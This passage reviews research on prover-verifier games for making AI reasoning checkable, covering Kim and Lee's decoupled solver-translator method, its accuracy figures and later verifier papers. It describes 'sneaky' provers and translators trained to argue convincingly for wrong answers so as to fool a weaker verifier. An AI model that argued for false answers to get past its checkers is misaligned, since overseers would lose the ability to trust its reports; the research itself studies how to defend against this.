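Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost to the game a legibility tax. They suggested that one model could find the answer by any means and a second could make the reasoning readable. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrote the solver's solutions, with a reward for keeping its answer and for convincing the verifier when that answer was right. A sneaky translator argued for wrong answers.

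On 1,024 school maths problems, the untrained model got 9.6% right and the trained solver got 57.0%. Accuracy was 56.9% with the translator added, but 22.3% in their version of the ordinary game. They read Kirchner and colleagues' results as showing a much smaller loss, from 80% to 60%.

The translator is trained to repeat the solver's answer and did so 99.8% of the time, so it couldn't lose much accuracy, and the 56.9% is weaker evidence than it seems. The important question is whether the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee didn't test this on people. They report that the translations became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the second verifier than the first.

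The ordinary game may also have done unusually badly in their tests. Their prover had to write its solution without reasoning first, which they mention as another possible cause of the loss. Their verifier also had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, and the gap was probably much larger in the setups that worked for Kirchner and colleagues.

### What the receiver has to know

Two-sender training needs correct answers, at least while the models are learning, to distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on problems with known answers will also write checkable solutions to other problems, but they used only one set of maths problems and didn't test this. They also doubt that the method suits judgements that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a face.

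The later paper *Verify to Amplify* (2026) aims to train a verifier that checks reasoning step by step, with guarantees that hold even if an adversary writes the steps. This would remove the need to train the verifier against one particular sneaky prover.

A verifier still has to understand the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested language models as prover and verifier without further training. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, answers that the verifier accepted were more often right than those it rejected, especially in chemistry and physics. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, the difference collapsed because the verifier didn't know enough to challenge the prover. It could reject an honest prover's sound argument as easily as accept a false one.
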